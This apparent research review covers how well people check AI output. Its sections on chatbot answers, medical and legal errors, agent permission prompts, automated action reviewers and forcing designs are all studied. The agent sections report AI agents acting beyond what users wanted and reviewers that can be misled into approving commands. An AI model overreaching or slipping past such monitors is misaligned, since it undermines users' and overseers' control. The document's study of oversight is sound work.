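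Employers could pay for accuracy, but this becomes expensive as assistants improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as AI errors disappear. In the running example, a bonus for each correct answer would have to be at least $107 to make a $1.50 check worthwhile at a 2% error rate, and $1,071 at 0.2%. The employer would owe that bonus on nearly every answer, including those that were right without a check.

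## Does checking catch the errors, and do experts do it better?

Users who check an answer can still miss the error, and some checks make people more confident in something false. Experts do better when they already know the right answer, but physicians and lawyers also accept wrong answers, including some who were taught about AI's weaknesses. There is no good general figure for how often users catch errors, because it depends on the kind of error, where the user looks and what they already know.

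If a user checks right and wrong answers equally often, the share of errors they stop is

share of answers checked × catch rate

A user who checks half the answers and catches 70% of the errors in them stops 35% of all errors, more than a user who checks every answer but catches only 25% of the errors. The second user would still look safer in a study that counted only clicks.

### Checking with a web search

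*Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025) reports that participants recognised about 70% of ChatGPT's right answers as right, but spotted a much smaller share of its wrong answers. The paper's introduction incorrectly gives 70% as the share of wrong answers they spotted.

Huang and Hong asked 15 people aged 22 to 27, with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. Twenty-eight answers were right and two were wrong. Participants first judged each answer from their own knowledge, then judged it again with ten Google results beside it. They could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "I'm not sure", and Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. The table shows averages per participant.

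| | Own knowledge | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 28 | 19.6 (70%) | 21.7 (77%) |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 2 | 1.0 (50%) | 0.53 (27%) |
| Time per question | 39 seconds | 82 seconds |

The search results made participants more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. After seeing them, participants rejected 27% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so a rejection was weak evidence of an error. The 50% figure for unaided judgement also overstates how well participants spotted errors. Participants rejected a wrong answer 15 times in the first round but called it incorrect only three times, so the other 12 rejections must have been "I'm not sure".

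One of the wrong answers was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The search results mentioned the symptoms of Parkinson's disease without clearly distinguishing the two diseases, and only three of the 15 participants rejected the answer after seeing the results.

Two wrong answers are far too few to estimate a general catch rate. The fall from 50% to 27% also narrowly missed statistical significance, and the search results always came in the second round, when people may have been more willing to commit themselves. Participants opened an average of 20 links across the 30 questions, so for many questions they read at most the list of results. Those who opened more links rejected more of the wrong answers (correlation 0.63). Reading the pages may work better than skimming the results, though people who opened more links may also have known more to begin with.

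Larger experiments on news found that searching for false stories can raise belief in them by about 20% (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023, *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*). This increase is relative, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that 3,006 people rated recently published stories, and those whom the researchers encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. Repeated experiments gave consistent results.

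The effect occurred mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. A likely reason is that searching for a false story turns up other pages that repeat it. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but the results for true stories from mainstream sources were inconsistent.

How well a web search catches a chatbot's error depends on where the error came from. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, the web often contained the same mistake as the chatbot, and opening ordinary web pages didn't predict accuracy. But if a chatbot invents a research paper, searching for the title should expose the error, because the web should contain nothing about that paper.

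### Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer

A second opinion is useful only if it depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and a user asks "Are you sure?" after each. If the chatbot confirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the user is left with about 86 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 8.6% of the confirmed answers are wrong, compared with 10% originally. An outside source that supports 95% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones would reduce this to about 1.2%.

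A chatbot asked to check its own answer is likely to give the same wrong answer again. If the model learned something false, it will probably repeat it. It also writes the second reply as a continuation of a conversation that already contains the error. Starting a new conversation removes the second problem and may expose an invented detail, because the model may invent a different one, but it won't correct a mistake the model has learned. When users object, a chatbot can also persuade them to accept its answer, as happened to some of Liu and colleagues' participants.

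Two New York lawyers relied on this kind of confirmation in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 personal injury case. They used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six court decisions that it had made up. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the citations when the other side and the court questioned them, and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. These copies were no better evidence than the original citations, but copies from a court's own records would have settled the matter. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

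A web search can also return an AI-written answer. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer this way may be comparing one model's answer with another's, which helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

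### How academic researchers check

Academic researchers ought to be good at checking, because tracing claims to their sources is part of their job. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 of them (11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers) use chatbots for their own work. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, and was then interviewed. The team didn't tell participants beforehand that the study was about verification, to avoid prompting them to check more.

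The study identified seven influences on whether participants checked the chatbot's answers. Three concerned the task: its type, how much accuracy mattered, and whether checking seemed worth the effort. The other four concerned the chatbot: how accurate the answer looked, whether it seemed relevant, whether it was consistent with earlier replies, and how much the participant trusted the tool.

The most troubling pattern was that participants who knew little about a topic, and so most needed to check, were often the least likely to do so. Those who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and went to the source, while those new to a subject often didn't check at all. Some said they took extra care with unfamiliar topics, but one admitted accepting an answer if it sounded plausible. People summarising papers checked selectively when they knew the paper, and often accepted the summary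 when they had never read it.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for something they were writing. This can be efficient, since much of what a researcher reads never reaches a paper. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that researchers may never get around to checking, and may build other ideas on the mistake in the meantime. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of a model and decided it made no difference to the task.

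When participants did check, the chatbots often made it hard.

| How they checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for sources | One person asked three times and got invented references, along with the same two links |
| Opened the links in the answer | Some pages no longer existed or were about something else |
| Searched the source for the chatbot's words | The chatbot had reworded the passage, so the search found nothing |
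| Compared the answer with their request | The opening repeated the request, which hid the fact that the rest had drifted from it |
| Relied on a tool's description of a paper | One person discarded a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review |

Checks outside the chatbot were generally more reliable. Participants searched Google Scholar to see whether references existed, and one ran a calculation in a programming tool because they didn't trust the chatbot's arithmetic. But even a successful check could mislead them. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper. Satisfied, they accepted the next two quotations without checking, although one correct quotation is very weak evidence that the next is correct.

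The study can't show what share of the errors participants caught, because nobody knew how many errors the answers contained. Thinking aloud also misses quick decisions to accept an answer, as Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge, so participants probably skipped more checks than the researchers could see.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether physicians' own knowledge protects them from a chatbot's errors. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional resources or both. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for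 half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

Assessors marked each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The group with unaltered recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

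These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the other three. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

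The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians would have been better off without an assistant that was wrong half the time. All the physicians had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, though it clearly didn't protect them completely.

Another experiment made checking compulsory, which makes it easier to see how well people check when they do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from the medical texts it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported the answer before they could keep or change their own.

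The assistant raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the assistant was right at first.

| | Physician thought a citation supported the assistant | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
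| Assistant wrong, physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were excellent at resisting wrong advice when the citations looked irrelevant, but poor at it when they looked relevant. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support a wrong answer, even though no passage really could. Chanda and colleagues point out that developers offer citations on the assumption that users will then scrutinize the answers, but the physicians here may have relied on the citations instead.

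The citations may not have caused the physicians to defer to the assistant. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated the passages more generously. The 35% figure also comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the accuracy of the answer and the quality of the citations separately, which would settle the question.

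Across both columns, when the assistant was wrong, physicians who began with the right answer gave it up in 17 of 48 cases (35%). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports higher estimates for ordinary participants, 60% to 82%, but the tasks were very different, so this is only a hint that expertise helps people keep a right answer.

The physicians made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. In 61 decisions, they began with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the assistant's right one. In 17, they gave up a right answer to follow bad advice. They caught some of the assistant's errors, but their final accuracy was no higher than its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two earlier randomised trials in which physicians working with a model also failed to clearly outperform the model alone. Physicians' review can still be useful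 if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones, because accuracy scores don't measure how dangerous an error is.

### Invented cases in court

When lawyers miss a chatbot's errors, the failure sometimes becomes public, because judges and opponents read what they file. Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

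Hicks (2026) says in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries on 12 October and found 885 for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

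The quarterly total has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". If he is right, fewer invented cases reach the courts mainly because models invent fewer, and lawyers may be checking no better than before.

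The database also can't show how well lawyers check, because it leaves out invented cases that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody has noticed. But an entirely invented case is one of the easiest errors to expose, since a lawyer can look for it in a legal database. When one reaches a judge, probably nobody looked it up. Tools built for lawyers don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering.

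Errors about real cases take more skill and time to catch. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery in which a lawyer used an AI search tool to help draft and condense arguments. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running its pilot of the tool. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying them himself.

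In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed the law. The cases it cited existed, so a search for their names would not have revealed the errors. The next day, the lawyer admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided, so the other side had to write to the court again.

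The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In July, the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, took these precautions into account and did not penalize the firm. She ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. She didn't require him to take another AI course, which she thought would be redundant because he had taken several and led the firm's own training.

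The lawyer knew about hallucinations and had the skill to read a court decision, so ignorance doesn't explain the error well. He had left the checking to colleagues, and when several people share a task like this, each can assume that another has read the source. His opponents caught the errors because they had a reason to look for them, but most people who use a chatbot have no opponent checking their work.

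### Does the skill fade?

If people lose knowledge or practice by relying on AI, they may become worse at catching its errors. Surveys offer early but weak evidence of this. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about their critical thinking when they use generative AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) summarises such research as showing that generative AI reduces self-reported cognitive effort. But people can spend less effort because they have handed over routine work, and self-reported effort doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

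Rani and colleagues tested people's performance instead. They followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, in week 2 and in week 4. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the truth. After the discussion, they judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

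With the chatbot, participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. This gain reflects unusually reliable advice, because the researchers had removed the six items out of 55 that the chatbot got wrong, so participants had good reason to agree with it.

Worryingly, participants' accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes, while their judgement of real news stayed about the same. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both tests came straight after a conversation with the chatbot.

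Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point gain. People may therefore have lost substantial skill or none, and there is no sign that a month of being corrected by a chatbot taught them to spot fakes themselves.

Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness could explain the steeper decline at the end of sessions. Tiredness alone does not quite explain it, because the first session should have been tiring too, but people may also have made less effort as the study went on. The study had no control group that judged the same kinds of items for four weeks without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It also used only 49 news items, and 38 of the 105 people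 who joined dropped out or failed attention checks.

Rani and colleagues cite a 2025 endoscopy study as finding that doctors became worse at detecting cancer alone after using an AI tool. This is closer to the concern about professionals, since it involved a skill that the doctors used in their work. But a before-and-after comparison can also reflect changes in the doctors' patients or workload. And the tool helped doctors find things in images, which is a different skill from checking a written answer. To find out whether chatbot users lose the ability to catch errors, researchers could assign some people to use an assistant for several months and others to work without one, then give both groups the same answers with planted errors.

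## What changes when users approve actions instead of reading answers?

Users approve nearly everything that an AI agent asks to do. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to do things like edit files, run commands or send messages. Most of these actions are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. But in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. This works for mistakes they can see and undo, but not for a command that does its damage in a second.

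### How an agent asks for permission

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which work on a programmer's own computer. In Claude Code's Manual mode, users must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, which sets technical limits on what it can change or contact, and needs the user's approval to go outside it. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

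A user can check a factual answer against a source, but to judge an action they have to predict what it will do and decide whether that fits what they asked for. The approval prompt often gives them little information for this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs any code in the script. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (some reports involved both).

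Agents also make far more requests than anyone would want to read. Suppose an agent makes 200 a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful 30-second reading catches 70% of the dangerous ones. Reading them all takes 100 minutes a day, and only about one request per working week is dangerous. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, each reading costs $0.25 and is worthwhile only if a dangerous action would cost more than about $360. A request to delete a backed-up file, which would cost much less than that, can look almost the same as a request to delete a customer database, which would cost much more.

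A wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it, so a user can put off checking it until then. Some actions have to be checked before they happen because they can't be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would take about eight such actions in every 1,000 tool calls.

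### What approval rates show

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the August announcement. Anthropic doesn't give the sample or period for either figure, so the increase could reflect different requests or users.

Users' 97% approval rate is similar to that of automated reviewers, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that approved about 99% of Codex's requests inside OpenAI. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes one that Gomes and McPeak built for the coding tool Cursor, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Users who reject 3% of actions are therefore not unusually permissive, though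 they may be rejecting the wrong ones.

Anthropic's experiment tested whether users would block a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

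The testers' own files were not at risk, so they were probably less careful than people working on their own projects. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. And Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and even if real users caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

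The same users can be much more critical of other requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one to improve it rather than because it is unsafe. But users who generally accepted whatever Claude proposed would not reject this many. Reading a plan doesn't guarantee independent judgement, though. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that 50 data analysts went with a coding agent's randomly assigned preference between two defensible methods 86% of the time.

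### Habituation or a different way of supervising?

Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approving each step about twice as often as new users do. Developers of these tools often attribute this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Users may then switch off prompts they were already ignoring. Or they may now watch the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong.

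Anthropic favours the second explanation because interruptions also rise with experience. People who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user interrupts.

The interruptions are reasonable evidence that experienced users are still watching, but not that they supervise more than before. A user who reviews each step can stop Claude by refusing a request, while one who approves everything automatically has to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supply context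 or corrections in about 3% of turns. The published rates are also averages, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who approve everything automatically.

The drop in the testers' catch rate is evidence of fatigue, and so are the rules people write to avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its checks switched off.

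Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Participants said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

Each explanation is probably right about part of the job. Experienced users seem to follow the work as a whole, but few people read individual prompts well. Users lose little safety by giving up prompts they barely read, and by watching they can catch an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach. Watching can't stop an instant deletion, so moving from approving each action to watching is reasonable only where something else blocks irreversible mistakes. Researchers could test how well users watch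 by planting both slow and instant errors in sessions with automatic approval, and comparing new users with experienced ones.

### Do developers review code written by AI?

With code, people get another chance to check after the agent has finished. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, which others can inspect before merging it into the project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li et al., 2025) studied 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged had no further changes, so maintainers accepted about 46% of the total exactly as submitted.

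*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% (20,621) of the pull requests from agents in popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Agents also wrote 71.6% of the review comments. As the paper points out, maintainers may have read some of the changes without commenting, so 61.4% is an upper limit on the share that went unread.

When people do comment on code changes, they seem to review AI-written code slightly more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. This result is compatible with the previous one, because a conversation exists only if somebody reviewed the change.

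The best comparison of code review with and without agents is Awan (2026), *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, which followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, along with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that agents made reviewers careless. However, some of the second group may have used AI privately, which would make the groups more alike. Developers working with agents also improved slightly on all three measures of testing, so they may have moved some of their checking from reading code to running it.

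*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers what happens before code reaches a reviewer, using almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Only 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in users' saved changes, although the agents themselves had replaced some of the rest.

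Yet when agents wrote more than 99% of a session's saved code, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as human-written code. The tasks may have differed, but the result suggests users' frequent objections don't remove the security problems. Users can miss a security hole because, unlike a broken button, it may not be noticeable when they try the program.

### Are there verifiers and accepters among agent users?

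The distinction between verifying and accepting applies only loosely to agents, because people can check an agent's work at several points. Someone who approves every command automatically but rejects a weak plan and tests the finished program accepts individual actions and verifies the result. Another user might read every command but never test what the agent built. Salerno and colleagues cite interviews that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Asking which of these a person does is more useful than asking whether they verify.

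Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote almost all the saved code in 41.1% of sessions and none of it in 25.0%. This split is between sessions, not necessarily between developers, since the same person might delegate a prototype and write a payment system by hand. The figures also don't show whether developers read the agents' code before accepting it.

### What replaces step-by-step approval

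Carefully reading everything an agent does is becoming impractical. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. The alternatives are to limit what an agent can do, have another AI review its actions, or make mistakes easier to undo.

A sandbox lets an agent take most actions without anyone having to review them. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

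Limits that users write have done less well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared these limits with individual approval and automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the system asked.

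Claude Code's auto mode relies partly on automated review and partly on developers being able to undo mistakes. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since developers can inspect and reverse the edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. It checks actions quickly at first, then takes a slower second look at any that seem suspicious.

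In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for example, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

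The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review that carefully. The table shows what happened to the dangerous commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the classifier couldn't settle, because they would have more time for each and a larger share of the requests would be dangerous. The experiment didn't test this.

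Automated review can also fail. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. People can undo some of the mistakes it misses if they notice in time. For example, a developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but can't make a password secret again after an agent has posted it publicly.

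## What makes people check more, and at what cost?

Measures that make users do some work before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance, but they often make users reject more correct answers too. Warnings and labels require little effort from users and usually have little effect. Many trials count only one type of error, either accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones, which makes it hard to tell whether users became better judges or just more suspicious. If a measure works mainly on people who already enjoy effortful thinking, the users who tend to accept answers without checking will continue to do so.

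### Warnings and labels

The easiest measure to add is a disclaimer that the assistant can make mistakes. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, tested such disclaimers on 1,417 people in Germany, using AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. They varied whether an answer carried a disclaimer, which sources it cited, what it was about and whether it was true, then looked at whether participants chose to verify it. Neither disclaimers nor sources made participants significantly more likely to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Participants mostly chose to verify answers they already doubted, so a disclaimer does little to make people check answers they don't doubt.

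A more elaborate set of cues had a small effect on whether older people said they would check chatbot answers. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots of answers to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half saw the plain answers, and half saw the same answers with generic labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short message recommending that they check reliable sources or ask a professional.

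People's intention to verify the answers averaged 4.41 on a seven-point scale without the cues and 4.72 with them. Their intention to rely on the answers was about 5 in both groups. The only behaviour Yu and colleagues recorded was whether people opened a panel of source information, which 27% did without the cues and 42% with them. After adjustment for differences between the groups, such as education, this gap could be due to chance. Opening the panel also involved very little checking, since it took one click and the panel contained only brief, neutral text.

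None of the answers was wrong, so the trial can't show whether the cues reduced over-reliance. People who saw the cues rated the same answers as slightly less trustworthy, which may be a small sign of under-reliance. The cues worked about equally well for people with high and low digital literacy, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

### A checking tool beside the chat

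A tool that checks the answer for the user helps more than a warning, if people use it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, ran an experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list, and the assistant gave a wrong answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no way to check.

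McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a warning icon alone made no difference to trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of participants clicked when they had the choice. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so a compulsory button is a better test of whether checking changes minds. It would also reach people who ignore an optional one.

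Every answer in the experiment was wrong, so doubt was always the right response. A good tool would confirm right answers as well as expose wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust the right answers once the tool confirmed them. It also measured how credible people found the answer rather than whether they acted on it. The tool also has to be accurate, because wrongly confirming an answer would probably make the user more confident in it.

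Liao and Sundar also varied how conversational the assistant was. People found the wrong answers more credible from a more conversational assistant, apparently because they were less inclined to see it as a machine that lacks judgement and can't detect emotion. This fits Yazan and colleagues' results for their warm chatbot.

A plainer style would be attractive because it requires no effort from users, so it could reach those who accept answers without checking. But warmth also seemed to raise agreement with right answers in Yazan and colleagues' quiz, so a plainer style might lower users' trust in all answers, right or wrong.

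### Making users think first

Designers can also stop users from accepting advice automatically, for example by hiding it until users have made their own decision. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. The best-known test predates the era of chatbots. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

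Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used "forcing" designs, which made them click to see the suggestion and explanation, wait 30 seconds, or choose for themselves first. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of those who saw its suggestion at once followed it, compared with 48% of those in the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient was 8% without forcing and 27% with it. People working without the AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing removed only part of the harm.

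Forcing didn't improve overall performance. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time without it and 57% with it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the published averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right more often, this loss would have mattered more and the gain less.

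Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing mainly helps people who like to think, by splitting participants at the median score on need for cognition. Among the higher scorers, forcing reduced the share who followed a wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the lower scorers, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been chance. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

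Their data give only mixed support for this. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the half with higher need for cognition and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The halves differed more on the harder task of also finding the best replacement. The higher half improved from 2% to 11%, and the lower half from 3% to about 6%, a gain that may again be due to chance. People low in need for cognition therefore seem to have noticed the AI's mistake about as often as the others, but had more trouble finding the best replacement.

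*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice on whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Users may also resist forcing. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people handled wrong advice best in the designs they liked and trusted least.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step changed, and some did both. The rest answered no questions.

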